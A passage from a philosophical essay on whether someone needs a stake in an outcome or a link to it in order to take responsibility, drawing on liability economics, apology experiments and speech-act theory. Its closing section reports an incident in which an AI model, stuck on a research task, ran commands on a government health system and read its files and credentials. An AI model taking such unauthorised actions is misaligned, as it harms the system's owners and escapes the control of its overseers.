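The stranger with the newspaper doesn't meet the conditions of any of these proposals. He spoke up only after the harm, so Champagne and Tonkens would count him as a martyr. He had no part in developing or using the software, so Kiener would deny that he can make himself answerable, and Taddeo and Blanchard would not let him take the gambit.

Announcing it earlier would not necessarily have made him responsible. Suppose he had written to the hospital before it switched the system on, promising to answer for every mistake it made, and the director had put his letter in a drawer. His consent might have been enough under the 2013 "blank check" version, if that extended to software like this and to people without rank. It would not be enough under the 2023 version, because the hospital did not need his letter to start the system. But if the hospital had refused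 to go ahead until an outsider signed, and he had signed, he would have helped to put the software in charge of the queue, and the family could reasonably ask him why he thought it was safe.

As things are, his announcement doesn't make him answerable for the late scan, let alone blameworthy. He can still offer to help. If he tells the family he will get the hospital's records and explain them, and they accept, he owes them that work. If he then loses interest, they can complain that he broke his promise, but he still isn't answerable for the delay.

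## Being affected by the outcome

Suppose the stranger with the newspaper had bought shares in the maker of the ranking software a week before the patient's scan. If news of the delay lowered the share price, the delay would affect him and he would meet the commitment condition. But he would know no more about the delay than before, and he would still have made no decision that contributed to it. If owning the shares makes him eligible to take responsibility, something about having a stake must explain why.

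### Three kinds of stake

The patient's stake is the harm to his health from late treatment. The investor's stake is a benefit, the profit he makes when hospitals buy the software. A third kind of stake is a penalty that a law or an agreement attaches to the outcome, such as damages, a fine or the loss of a job.

Penalties are different because they usually presuppose that somebody is responsible, as the health minister's risk of losing her job did. The maker owes damages only if it is liable, so the prospect of paying them can't be what makes it liable. If it could, a court could make it right to fine the newspaper reader simply by fining him, because the fine would give him the stake he lacked. Likewise, a commander who accepts strict criminal liability for her robots gains a stake in what they do only because she has accepted that liability.

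Stakes that people create by agreement have the same problem. Douglas and colleagues mention Microsoft's promise to pay the legal costs of people who use its tools GitHub Copilot and Azure OpenAI Service if what they make with them turns out to infringe copyright. The promise explains both why Microsoft loses money when a user loses such a case and why the user can claim the money from Microsoft. Microsoft's loss doesn't explain the claim, because there would be no loss without the claim.

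Some penalties don't depend on responsibility. Suppose the hospital cuts everyone's annual bonus, including the porters', when urgent treatments are late. A porter then has a stake in the delay whether or not anyone thinks he is responsible for it, so appealing to that stake isn't circular. But nobody would conclude that the bonus scheme made him responsible for the late scan. An argument for requiring a stake therefore has to rest on exposure or benefit, or on how the threat of a penalty affects people's decisions.

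### Skin in the game

The incentive argument is that people decide more carefully when they will suffer from their own mistakes. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, propose that anyone involved in an action that might harm others should be exposed to some damage from it. Their favourite precedent is a law in Hammurabi's code, about 3,800 years old, under which a builder was put to death if his house collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows more about the foundations than the client or any inspector, so he could cut corners there unnoticed, and the penalty gives him a reason not to. They don't insist that the punishment match the harm, and they also count the risk of losing money, losing reputation or being shamed as skin in the game.

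A simple calculation shows how the incentive works. A trader can deploy a system that will earn her 10,000 but has a 1% chance of causing other people a loss of 5,000,000. The expected loss is 50,000, five times her gain, so she ought not to deploy it. If she has to bear a share *s* of any loss, deploying it is worth this much to her on average:

10,000 − *s* × 50,000

This is positive whenever *s* is below 0.2. If she bears none of the loss, she makes 10,000, and if she bears a tenth of it, she still makes 5,000. A trader who cares only about her average return switches the system on unless she bears more than a fifth of the loss.

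The incentive gets worse when someone makes such decisions repeatedly. Taleb and Sandis model a person who earns a bonus in good years, never pays one back, and loses the position after the first bad year. A manager on these terms might receive a tenth of the profit in good years and have to choose between two products. The first has a 90% chance each year of making 100 and a 10% chance of losing 100, for an average profit of 80 a year. The second has a 99% chance of making 100 and a 1% chance of losing 10,000, for an average loss of 1 a year. Over a career of at most twenty years, she can expect bonuses of about 79 from the first product and about 180 from the second. She earns more by choosing the product that loses money on average, because its losses are rare and somebody else pays for them.

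But a stake influences people only through what they believe. If the trader thinks the chance of the 5,000,000 loss is 0.1% instead of 1%, she will expect to lose only 5,000, even if she has to bear the whole loss, and she will go ahead. In a note, Taleb and Sandis cite work by Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate on overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies and end up taking more risk. Taleb and Sandis reply that a stake also acts as a filter, because bad drivers eventually leave the road and bad forecasters go bankrupt, so they stop harming others. This works reasonably well for people who cause many small harms, but it would remove the trader only after she had caused the 5,000,000 loss.

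Even if the incentive argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a person must have a stake in an outcome to be responsible for it. Taleb and Sandis argue that people already involved in a risky action ought to have something to lose. If a stake were required for responsibility, people with nothing to lose couldn't be responsible. Taleb and Sandis would surely reject this, since they think it immoral to expose others to great risk while accepting responsibility only if nothing goes wrong. That criticism makes sense only if the person is responsible when something does go wrong, even if she has arranged to lose nothing by it.

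### When the decider cannot pay

Suppose the law makes the trader liable for the whole 5,000,000. Legally, *s* is now 1, but she owns only 500,000, so she can pay at most a tenth of the loss. Her expected payment is 5,000, and deploying the system still leaves her 5,000 ahead, so full legal liability does not deter her. Even if a court could also take the 10,000 she earned, her expected payment would rise by only 100.

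Lawyers call people who can't pay what they owe *judgment proof*. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows that such a person treats any liability above her assets as a penalty equal to her assets. In one of his examples, an electricity company with $100 million in assets is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

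The second effect can occur even when the activity is worthwhile. Suppose the trader would earn 100,000 by deploying the system, which justifies the risk. Suppose also that a safety check costing 8,000 would halve the chance of an accident. The check would save other people 25,000 on average, so she ought to pay for it. But if she is strictly liable, it saves her only 2,500 on average, because she expects to pay at most 500,000 if an accident happens.

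Shavell points out that a negligence rule gives people like her a stronger incentive than strict liability does, because someone who takes proper care owes nothing under it. If the trader owned 900,000, the check would save her 4,500 under strict liability, less than the check costs. Under a negligence rule that required the check, it would save her the full 9,000 she could otherwise expect to pay, so she would do it.

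Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares two ways of giving people more to lose, one of which is to make them insure. If the trader had to buy cover for the full 5,000,000, a fair premium would be 50,000, which would deter her because she stands to earn only 10,000. A rule that her cover and remaining assets must together exceed 1,000,000 would also be enough to deter her.

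However, insurance can make people careless. In the version where deploying the system is worthwhile, an insurer that can see whether the trader did the safety check will reduce her premium by 25,000 if she did, so she will pay for it. If the insurer can't see this, a fully insured trader gains nothing by any check. She would skip even one that cost 1,000, which she would have bought when her own 500,000 was at risk. The other remedy is to let people take part only if they have enough assets. This doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to be careful, but Shavell notes that it excludes some people whose activity would do more good than harm.

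All of this concerns how to deter people and ensure that victims are compensated. How much the trader can pay does not affect how responsible she is. If it did, she would be only a tenth as responsible as a rich trader who made the same decision, and she could become even less responsible by moving her savings into her husband's name.

### Who should pay for a risky practice

The fairness argument for requiring a stake is that people who gain from a risky activity should bear its costs. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, defend something close to this for fully self-driving cars. They doubt that users could stay alert enough to prevent crashes. They assume that self-driving cars would have fewer accidents than ordinary cars, which in Germany had about one accident involving injury per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. If users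 can't in practice intervene, it would be a kind of defamation for the state to blame them for failing to. But Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think users should share the cost of the harm, through a tax or compulsory insurance that might depend partly on how far each person travels.

Suppose a self-driving car injures someone once every two million kilometres, and the average accident costs 100,000. If all users shared the cost, someone who travels 10,000 kilometres a year would pay 500 a year. If only the user of the car that crashed had to pay, about one user in 200 would face a bill for 100,000 each year. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject holding that user personally responsible for the accident, because she did nothing different from the other users and was only unlucky.

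Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also reject a compromise on which luck affects blame once a driver has done something slightly wrong. Thomas Nagel held that a careless driver who kills a child has much more to reproach himself with than an equally careless driver who meets nobody, whereas a faultless driver has nothing to reproach himself with. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that hardly anyone who uses a car is entirely faultless, since all drivers know that they put others at risk, often for trips they don't need to make. If a tiny fault were enough for luck to matter, every driver would be open to severe blame for an accident, which they consider absurd. Someone who thinks an unnecessary trip is no fault could resist the argument, but would still have to say how large a fault must be before luck matters.

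Sharing the cost seems fair, but mainly because users put other people at risk, which is a form of involvement. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin themselves say that users should carry the burden because they take part in a practice that is risky and costly for others. A volunteer who delivers meals in a self-driving car at her own expense gains nothing from it, but it would be odd to exempt her from the insurance. Nobody would expect a café owner to pay for the crashes, even if he gains a good deal because the cars make it easier for customers to reach him.

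Robert Nozick objected to charging people for benefits they merely receive. If your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street, you don't owe them a day of your time just because you have enjoyed listening. The café owner can raise this objection, but people who use self-driving cars can't, because they chose to use them.

Benefit matters more when someone holds the proceeds of a wrong. A person who innocently inherits a stolen painting ought to give it back. If the maker of the ranking software had increased its profits by skipping safety tests, the investor might owe the patient part of his dividends, even though he had no say in the decision. He would be liable without being involved, and this is probably the best support for the "affected" half of the commitment condition. But the support is narrow, because he would owe at most what he had gained,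 and nobody could expect him to explain why the maker skipped the tests. In the original case he doesn't owe even that, because the maker tested the software properly.

### Caring how things turn out

Another possible reason for requiring a stake is that affected people care about the outcome. Someone who is indifferent to late scans is unlikely to do much about them, even if she solemnly takes responsibility for them. Affected people may also know things that others don't. Douglas and colleagues observe that different groups of stakeholders may identify risks that others overlook or disregard, which is a reason not to leave risk assessment to engineers alone. A patient who has lain in a corridor waiting for a result may think of a safeguard that the maker didn't think of.

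This is a good reason to consult him, but it doesn't show that responsibility requires a stake in the outcome. People often care about outcomes that can't affect them. The retired road engineer in another country may care more about the safety of the neighbourhood's streets than many residents do. And the lorry driver's agent-regret comes from his part in the death, not from anything he lost by it.

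A stake can also make people care about the wrong thing. The investor cares about late scans only if they affect the share price, so he would be content if they continued and nobody found out. The hospital director's stake gives her a reason to get urgent scans read in time. But once a scan is late, the same stake gives her a reason to hide the delay or let the radiologist take the blame. If responsibility requires concern, the condition should be concern, not a stake. A stake might help convince others that someone's concern is sincere, but concern can be sincere without one.

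### Deciders with nothing to lose

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) says that deciding about a risk, benefiting from it and being exposed to it are "distinct but compatible" roles, and looks for ethically problematic combinations of them. Douglas and colleagues use the same roles to classify relationships between the people connected with an AI system into five types, a classification they take from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff.

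| Relationship | Does the decider benefit? | Is the decider exposed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Yes | Yes | Someone who lets an untested program invest her own savings |
| Guarantor | No | Yes | Microsoft, towards users covered by its copyright promise |
| Negative externality | Yes | No | The developer of software that designs surgical tools, towards the workers who 3D-print them |
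| Paternalism | No | No | The same developer, towards the patient in the operation |
| Adjudication | No | No | A regulator who decides whether others may use a system |

In paternalism, the people who benefit from the risk also bear it, whereas in adjudication one group benefits and another bears the risk. The software developer appears twice because the classification describes one relationship at a time. The classification is slightly too favorable to the developer, who presumably also makes money from the patient's operation.

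If people had to be exposed to an outcome to be responsible for it, the deciders in the last three rows would all be excused. The worst case is the negative externality, which includes the trader if she keeps the 10,000 and other people bear the whole loss. Someone who doesn't bear a risk is more willing to take it, which economists call *moral hazard*. The requirement would let her escape responsibility by making sure that all the harm fell on others, which is what people would want to hold her responsible for.

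A defender could count benefits as well as exposure to risk, as the working form of the commitment condition does. The trader then has a stake, because she stands to gain 10,000. But she could get rid of it by promising the money to charity before she switched the system on. She would still have put the same people at the same risk, and it is hard to believe that the promise would settle what she owed them. The weaker requirement still excuses the regulator, who neither benefits nor bears any risk.

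Douglas and colleagues give a further reason to hold such decision-makers responsible. Unlike a passenger who chose to get into a self-driving taxi, a pedestrian has to share the street with it and can do little about how it drives except campaign for a ban. Drawing on work by Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm, they say that the taxi's developer *dominates* the pedestrian if it can impose risks on her and nothing effectively limits its power to do so. Laws can limit that power, and so can the developer's responsibilities to her, which require it to reduce the risks and account for its decisions. If the developer bore some of the risk itself, its self-interest would also protect her a little, so she depends more on its being responsible when it bears none.

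The commitment condition excuses none of these deciders, because they are all involved. It would excuse them only if being affected were a separate requirement.

### The patient, the judge and the auditor

We can test whether a stake matters by changing how much someone stands to lose while keeping what she did the same. Suppose the radiologist would lose a bonus if any urgent patient got treatment late, but she still read the same scans in the same order and knew no more about the ranking. She would have had more reason to worry about the list that morning, but it is hard to see how the bonus could make her any more answerable for the delay.

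A worse injury would likewise strengthen the patient's claim against others without making him responsible for his own late treatment. It would be different if he had ignored his symptoms for a month. Taleb and Sandis say that people act wrongly, though not morally wrongly, when they expose themselves to great harm that they could have foreseen and avoided. The patient might then blame himself for part of what happened, but only because he had waited. He would have no reason to blame himself if he had gone to the hospital at once and suffered the same injury.

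A stake in the outcome is a reason to take a decision away from a judge. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a decision by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, in favour of a canal company because he owned shares in it. Nobody supposed that the shares had influenced him. Professional rules also stop auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit. Yet judges and auditors are responsible for their decisions. A judge with no connection to either party has to give reasons for her ruling, and she deserves blame if she didn't bother to read the evidence.

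A bad ruling may damage a judge's reputation, which Taleb and Sandis count as skin in the game, but this gives her a stake in judging well, not in who wins. It also works like a penalty, since a bad ruling harms her reputation only because people already regard the ruling as her responsibility. The law even removes some other penalties she might face. In England and the United States, a losing party generally can't sue a judge for damages over a ruling, however mistaken, and has to appeal instead.

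Suppose the hospital had hired an outside auditor, for a fixed fee, to test the ranking system before it went into use, and she had approved it without running the tests. She would neither gain nor lose from the late scan, but she would be responsible for approving the system, and the patient's family could demand an explanation from her. If the system's maker had secretly promised her a bonus for approving it, she would have had a stake in the decision, and the family could also complain that she should have refused either the bonus or the job.

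## Whether the condition is necessary or only makes a claim of responsibility credible

The auditor had nothing to gain or lose by the late scan, but if she said that she took responsibility for approving the system, the patient's family would have no trouble taking her seriously. The stranger with the newspaper has neither a stake nor a link, and most people would distrust him. The usual objection to the commitment condition starts from this distrust. It says that a claim of responsibility is hard to believe when the condition isn't met, but that the claim could still be valid. Someone who defends the condition might mean any of three things:

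- *The responsibility claim:* a person with no stake in an outcome and no link to it is not responsible for it.
- *The binding claim:* if such a person says that she takes responsibility, her words put her under no obligation.
- *The credibility claim:* if she says so, other people have little reason to believe that she will act on it.

The credibility claim can be true when the other two are false. Suppose the retired road engineer abroad writes to the neighbourhood's residents, promising to go through the accident figures every month for a year and to press the council about them, and the residents accept. Suppose also that nine in ten people who make such offers online give up within weeks. The residents then have little reason to expect much from her. But if she gives up, they can fairly complain that she let them down, which makes sense only if her promise bound her. The monthly check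 is therefore her responsibility for that year, although she had no stake in the streets and no link to them when she wrote.

If the residents learn that she kept similar promises to two other towns, they should trust her more, but she doesn't owe them any more than she did before. The same is true of people involved in the outcome. A hospital director with a reputation for lying would still be answerable for buying the ranking system, even if nobody believed what she said about putting things right.

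T.M. Scanlon's theory of promising makes the credibility claim harder to separate from the binding claim. He thinks promises bind because the promiser deliberately assures someone that she will do something. If nobody believes the engineer, she has assured nobody, and perhaps she owes nothing. In that case the credibility claim would support the binding claim. But suppose a friend who is always late promises to meet you at the station. You don't believe him, so you book a taxi, though you don't tell him not to come. If he stays at home, he has still broken his promise. Owens can explain this easily, because on his theory you gained control over your friend's obligation whether or not you expected him to come. Scanlon's defenders could say that the friend wrongs you in some other way, perhaps by not taking you seriously, but that seems a roundabout way to describe a broken promise.

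The engineer's promise concerns the future, so it doesn't make her answerable for accidents that happened before she wrote. The claim that the condition is necessary for responsibility is much harder to refute for past harms, because she made no decisions about them that she could account for.

### Void undertakings and insincere ones

In his 1955 Harvard lectures, published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J.L. Austin distinguished utterances that describe things from those with which people do things, such as promising, apologising, betting and naming a ship. Such acts can go wrong, though they can't be false.

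An utterance *misfires*, and the act is void, if there is no accepted procedure for what the speaker is trying to do, if she is the wrong person to use the procedure, or if the participants carry it out incorrectly or leave it unfinished. In one of Austin's examples, someone who hasn't been chosen to name a ship smashes the bottle against the hull and announces that it is called the *Mr Stalin*, but the ship does not get the name. An utterance is an *abuse* if the act takes effect but the speaker lacks the appropriate thoughts or intentions, or doesn't behave accordingly afterwards. A man who promises to repay a loan without intending to has still made a promise, which is why the lender can accuse him of bad faith.

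The binding claim is about misfires, where an attempt to take responsibility fails to take effect. On this claim, a stake in the outcome or a link to it makes someone the right person to take responsibility, much as being appointed makes someone the right person to name a ship. The credibility claim is about the risk of abuse, where someone takes responsibility insincerely.

Whether the stranger's announcement misfires depends on what he means it to do. If he is admitting that the delay was his fault, it misfires, because he did nothing that could have been at fault. His sincerity doesn't help, any more than it would have helped the man with the bottle. If he is offering to find out what happened and tell the family, it is hard to see why he would be the wrong person. But Austin pointed out that a bet isn't made until someone takes it up, and the family likewise have to accept the stranger's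 offer. If they throw his letter away, the undertaking misfires, but only because it is incomplete.

Suppose the family accepts, and the stranger does everything he said he would: he gets the records, spends his weekends reconstructing the order of the queue, and writes them a clear account of the morning. He meant what he said and followed it through, so this isn't an abuse, but his good work doesn't show that his undertaking was valid. If a man pretends to be a registrar and conducts a wedding, the couple aren't married, even if he then gives them years of excellent advice. Somebody who accepts the binding claim could say that the stranger was doing the family a favour all along.

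We can test this by asking what he would owe the family if he stopped halfway. Someone who is only doing a favour can stop when he likes. But if the family sent away a solicitor who offered to run the inquiry, he can't just stop writing, any more than the traffic campaigner could stop after his neighbours dropped their petition. It seems that the undertaking took effect, and that neither of Austin's two kinds of failure describes it. The family were right to wonder whether he would do the work, but this was no reason to think he couldn't bind himself to do it.

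### What hearing a claim tells people

The family have to decide how much to believe him before he has done anything. Suppose that 100 people could offer to take responsibility for something, and that half of them would follow through. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of each kind make the offer if they give up nothing by making it, and how many if they give up something.

| | Sincere people who make it (of 50) | Insincere people who make it (of 50) | Chance that someone who makes it is sincere |
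|---|---|---|---|
| Free claim, made by 80% of both groups | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Costly claim, made by 80% of the sincere and 20% of the insincere | 40 | 10 | 80% |

Hearing the free claim tells the family nothing, because they would have put the chance at 50% anyway. The costly claim is good evidence because sincere people are four times as likely to make it. The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, uses odds:

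odds of sincerity after the claim = odds before × (share of sincere people who make it ÷ share of insincere people who make it)

Making a claim that requires a sacrifice raises the odds that the person is sincere from 1:1 to 4:1. The same rule applies to people who don't make the claim. They include ten sincere people and 40 insincere ones, so the chance that any one of them is sincere falls from 50% to 20%. This can be unfair to sincere people who can't make the sacrifice.

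If the stranger has no stake in the outcome or link to it, the family start with lower odds that he is sincere. Suppose that only 10% of complete outsiders who might make such an offer would act on it. After a demanding claim of the same kind, the chance that he is sincere is about 31%. To raise it to 80%, he would have to do something that sincere outsiders are 36 times as likely to do as insincere ones. This would be difficult but possible, and the director would have to do much less.

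The stranger must be both sincere and able to do what he offers. If there is an 80% chance that he is sincere, and a sincere outsider has only a 25% chance of getting the hospital's records, the family has a 20% chance of getting their explanation. Involvement helps most with ability, since the director can open the files herself and the engineer knows what her code did. A stake in the outcome may make someone more willing, but it doesn't give her access to anything. The family might also find the stranger's offer insulting, as Kiener thinks, but that isn't evidence that he would break his word.

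### Experiments on costly apologies

Psychologists have tested whether people believe an apology more readily when the apologiser has to give something up to make it. The idea comes from biology and economics. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about their research, likens such apologies to a peacock's tail and an expensive degree. Each may show a good quality because it would be harder to produce without that quality.

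Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, describe two kinds of wrongdoer. One has harmed a partner by accident and wants to go on cooperating, while the other would exploit him again. Both gained *b*ₑ from the wrong. Each later round of cooperation is worth *b*𝒸 to the cooperative one. If the partner takes her back, there is a probability *w* of another round each time, which makes *w*/(1 − *w*) further rounds on average. An apology costing *a* then separates the two if:

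*b*ₑ < *a* < *b*𝒸 × *w*/(1 − *w*)

Suppose the cooperative wrongdoer and the exploiter each gained 100 from the wrong, a round of cooperation is worth 50, and the chance of another round, *w*, is 0.8. The cooperative wrongdoer can expect four more rounds, worth 200, so she will give up 150 to apologise. The exploiter won't, because that is more than a single wrong brings in. If *w* is only 0.5, she can expect one more round, worth 50. The exploiter would give up that much too, so the size of an apology can't distinguish them.

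In the model, an apology is worth paying for if the person apologizing has a stake in the relationship with the victim, whether or not he has a stake in the harm. The stranger doesn't expect to meet the family again, so the model gives him no reason to pay. If he pays anyway, the family has to explain it some other way, perhaps by kindness or a wish for publicity.

Ohtsubo and Watanabe ran three experiments with students at a small private university in Japan. In the first, 60 students imagined that a friend had borrowed their electronic dictionary and returned it a week late. Half read that the friend apologised, and half read that the friend apologised and bought them lunch. Students rated the apology 0.88 standard deviations more sincere when it came with lunch, a large difference.

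But a free lunch may simply put people in a better mood, so the costs in the second experiment did not benefit the victim. In one story, the friend gave up a flight and bought another ticket to apologise sooner. The 77 students who read such stories also found the costly apologies more sincere, by about one standard deviation.

The third experiment used real money. The experimenters told each of 42 students that an anonymous partner, whom they had invented, had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and left the student 200. Every student then received the same short handwritten apology, but half believed that the partner had paid 500 yen to send it, and half believed that sending it had been free. Those who believed the partner had paid rated the apology 1.11 standard deviations more sincere. When the students were allowed to send a complaint, 7 of the 21 who believed the apology had been free did so, compared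 with 1 of the 21 who believed the partner had paid. That student wrote on the form that the partner wouldn't really pay.

In a follow-up story, some students read that the wrongdoer had waited for an hour outside their workplace to apologise, and they rated his apology 4.67 out of 5 for sincerity on average. Others read that a train accident had stranded him for an hour, and they rated it 3.41, lower than the 3.83 for an ordinary apology that involved no sacrifice. He lost an hour in both stories but chose to lose it only in the first, which suggests that a loss makes an apology more credible when it is chosen. People who are badly affected by a harm often did not choose to be, so a stake of that kind may do little to show that they mean what they say.

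The effect doesn't seem to be peculiar to Japan. *Are costly apologies universally perceived as being sincere?* (Ohtsubo, Watanabe and colleagues) repeated the test in seven countries, including Chile, Indonesia and the Netherlands, and found the same pattern. The effect on forgiveness is less clear. In an earlier study, a costly apology for an accident seemed more sincere but did not make people more forgiving. *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness* (Ohtsubo and Higuchi) tried and failed to reproduce that result, although cost still had more to do with sincerity than with forgiveness. A victim can also reasonably believe that someone is sorry and still not want her to have anything to do with the scans again.

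These experiments measure what people believe, not whether those beliefs are right. The apologisers were fictional, so none of them was really sorry. The apologiser was also always the wrongdoer, so no experiment tests someone with no link to the harm.

The nearest test is a 2014 study of "superfluous apologies" by Alison Wood Brooks, Hengchen Dai and Maurice Schweitzer. On rainy days, an actor at a railway station asked strangers if he could borrow their phones. When he first said he was sorry about the rain, 47% lent him one, compared with 9% when he just asked. He had no link to the rain and lost nothing by apologising, yet people trusted him more. But nobody thought he was accepting responsibility for the weather. They heard sympathy, which the stranger with the newspaper could also offer without claiming anything more.

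### Whom people blame when a machine does harm

Experiments on automated systems test how people divide responsibility among those who took part, which is a different question. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. This may be another case of the human operator absorbing blame that belongs elsewhere.

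*The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on the limits of governing groups of humans and AI agents, cites Noh's evidence that ordinary people spread responsibility across networks of humans and machines. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) examines an earlier step, how people pick out *the* cause of a harm when human habits, a system fault and poor oversight all contributed.

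All of this research is about candidates who had some part in the events. It fits the responsibility claim reasonably well, since people look for someone who did something, but it doesn't test that claim because the choice never includes an outsider. It doesn't test the credibility claim either, though an experiment could easily do so. Participants could read about the late scan and then about an offer by the director, the investor or a stranger to find out what had happened. The offer would require either some sacrifice from that person or none. Participants would then rate how likely she was to keep her word and, separately, whether she would do wrong by breaking it. If the two ratings diverged for the stranger, people would be distinguishing credibility from obligation in the way the engineer's case suggests.

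### Relationships and trustworthiness

The philosophers Niël Conradie and Saskia Nagel argued in 2025 that people can have good reason to take responsibility even when they don't meet the conditions for being held responsible. They based their case on relationships and trustworthiness. A similar argument might apply to the hospital director. She did nothing wrong, and she could truthfully tell the family so and do nothing more. But her patients still have to rely on her, and they can judge what sort of person she is by how she responds to a harm that nobody can blame her for. If she visits the family, explains how the queue worked and has someone start checking the low-ranked scans, she shows that she cares about more than staying out of trouble. A trustworthy director would want to do these things, so she has a reason to take responsibility even though nobody could have demanded it.

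A person can be trustworthy without being trusted. If the family refuse to see her, she still has the same reason to change the checks. The argument therefore gives people a reason to take responsibility, and being believed is only a likely result.

It also relies on a link to people, which is not the link that the commitment condition requires. Suppose the patient's oldest friend is a retired nurse. She had no part in the scan and stands to lose nothing by the delay, although she is upset about it. She tells the family that she will find out what happened. They have excellent reason to believe her, and they would have grounds for complaint if she forgot. She fails the commitment condition, unless caring about someone counts as being affected by whatever happens to him. So the credibility claim is also false if it is meant to hold without exception.

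*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* gives a more general reason to take relationships seriously. It treats holding one another responsible as a way of demanding moral regard and of taking part in a shared community. That works only if the one being held responsible can understand the demand and respond to it. The friend and the stranger can do that, but the ranking software can't.

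*Find the Gap* argues that responsibility requires a kind of vulnerability, and a defender of the "affected" half of the condition might cite it in support. Software lacks this vulnerability because it has no feelings that a complaint could touch. On this account, the bigger problem is that the people who build and run automated systems often lack it too, because large organisations divide decisions among so many people that few have a role in which they must face those the system may harm. This describes the engineer well, since she has left the maker and will probably never hear of the patient. But the vulnerability she lacks is exposure to his demands, and a stake in the outcome wouldn't provide it. An engineer who still worked for the maker could lose a bonus over late scans without ever learning the patient's name. The auditor gets the same fee whatever happens to the patient, but she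 has to face his family if an inquiry calls them all.

### What can replace a stake

People who have no stake can give themselves one. Suppose the stranger deposits 20,000 with the family's solicitor and agrees to lose it if he hasn't delivered his account by the end of the year. The work will take time worth 5,000 to him. The deposit costs him almost nothing if he means to do the work, because he will get it back, but it costs him 20,000 if he means to walk away. A bond can therefore be better evidence of sincerity than the 500-yen fee in the experiment, which sincere and insincere people would both have lost.

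The stranger has this stake only because of his undertaking, so, like a fine, it can't explain why he is responsible. But it can explain why the family should believe him, because a man with 20,000 to lose will probably finish the job however the money came to be at risk. This raises a difficulty for the credibility claim. If the claim requires a stake that existed before the undertaking, the bond is a counterexample, and if any stake will do, anyone with enough money can meet the requirement.

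Reputation can make a claim of responsibility credible without a deposit. Ohtsubo and Watanabe describe a model by Joan Silk and colleagues of why female monkeys can believe one another's grunts, which signal that an approach is peaceful and are easy to make. A monkey caught deceiving another loses the chance of peaceful dealings with her in future, so she does better by being honest. Similarly, a professional accident investigator could lose all her later work over one whitewash. If she says that she will find out why the scan was late, the family can believe her even if she has posted no bond and has no financial stake in the outcome.

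Holding office can make a person more able, as well as more willing, to follow through on a claim of responsibility. The new health minister can order the hospital to produce its records, and if she loses her post, her successor inherits the file. An enforceable duty also helps because it doesn't depend on the victim's resolve. Ohtsubo and Watanabe doubt that a threat of punishment can make an apology believable when the apology requires no sacrifice. A victim who says "I'll punish you if you do it again" is letting the wrongdoer off this time, which suggests he won't punish her next time either. A contract or a statute avoids this problem by leaving the decision to punish to a court or a regulator.

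A stake can also make a claim of responsibility less believable. It may make people more careful before a harm, but afterwards it gives them a reason to say whatever will limit the damage. If the investor goes on television to take responsibility the week the maker's shares fall, viewers will suspect that he is trying to protect his investment. Suppose that his sort of stake makes 60% of insincere people willing to make the costly claim in the table, instead of 20%. Then 30 insincere people make it along with the 40 sincere ones, and the chance that a claimant is sincere drops from 80% to 57%. Insincere people with nothing to gain are less likely to make the claim. This is one reason governments choose people without ties to those involved to chair public inquiries.

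### The Medicare hearing

On 6 October 2026 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee. On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model had got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance system. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the model's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it ran commands on the government system, read internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached any patient's records.

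According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public later that month. OpenAI was plainly involved and had much to lose, so it met the commitment condition in both ways. Australians still had to judge whether it would behave differently in future.

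Kwon's apology is weak evidence of regret. He told the committee, "We should have handled our responsibilities better," but by then Albanese had described the breach to the United Nations, and a company that felt no regret would have been under the same pressure to apologise. It is also unclear how freely he came. Dinheiro Vivo says the committee had summoned him, whereas SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) says the company decided to send him. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, declined to appear. His absence counts slightly against the company, as avoiding a claim that requires some sacrifice would, although Kwon is senior and had flown in from the United States.

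OpenAI's stake made it harder to tell whether its apology was sincere. The government wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* notes that AI companies want the country to relax its copyright law so that they can train models on books and music. A company in that position would want to be on good terms with parliament whether or not it was sorry.

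The email of 10 September is better evidence than anything Kwon said. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without the email. A company that cared only about its reputation could have kept quiet. But OpenAI sent the email weeks after discovering the breach, and sent it to a generic inbox. Kwon explained that staff had wanted to establish more of the facts first, and had thought of the breach as a technical matter for technical people. That may be true, though a company that hoped nobody important would notice might have sent the same email. OpenAI may also have feared that the breach would come out anyway, since it had found the breach during a review that followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

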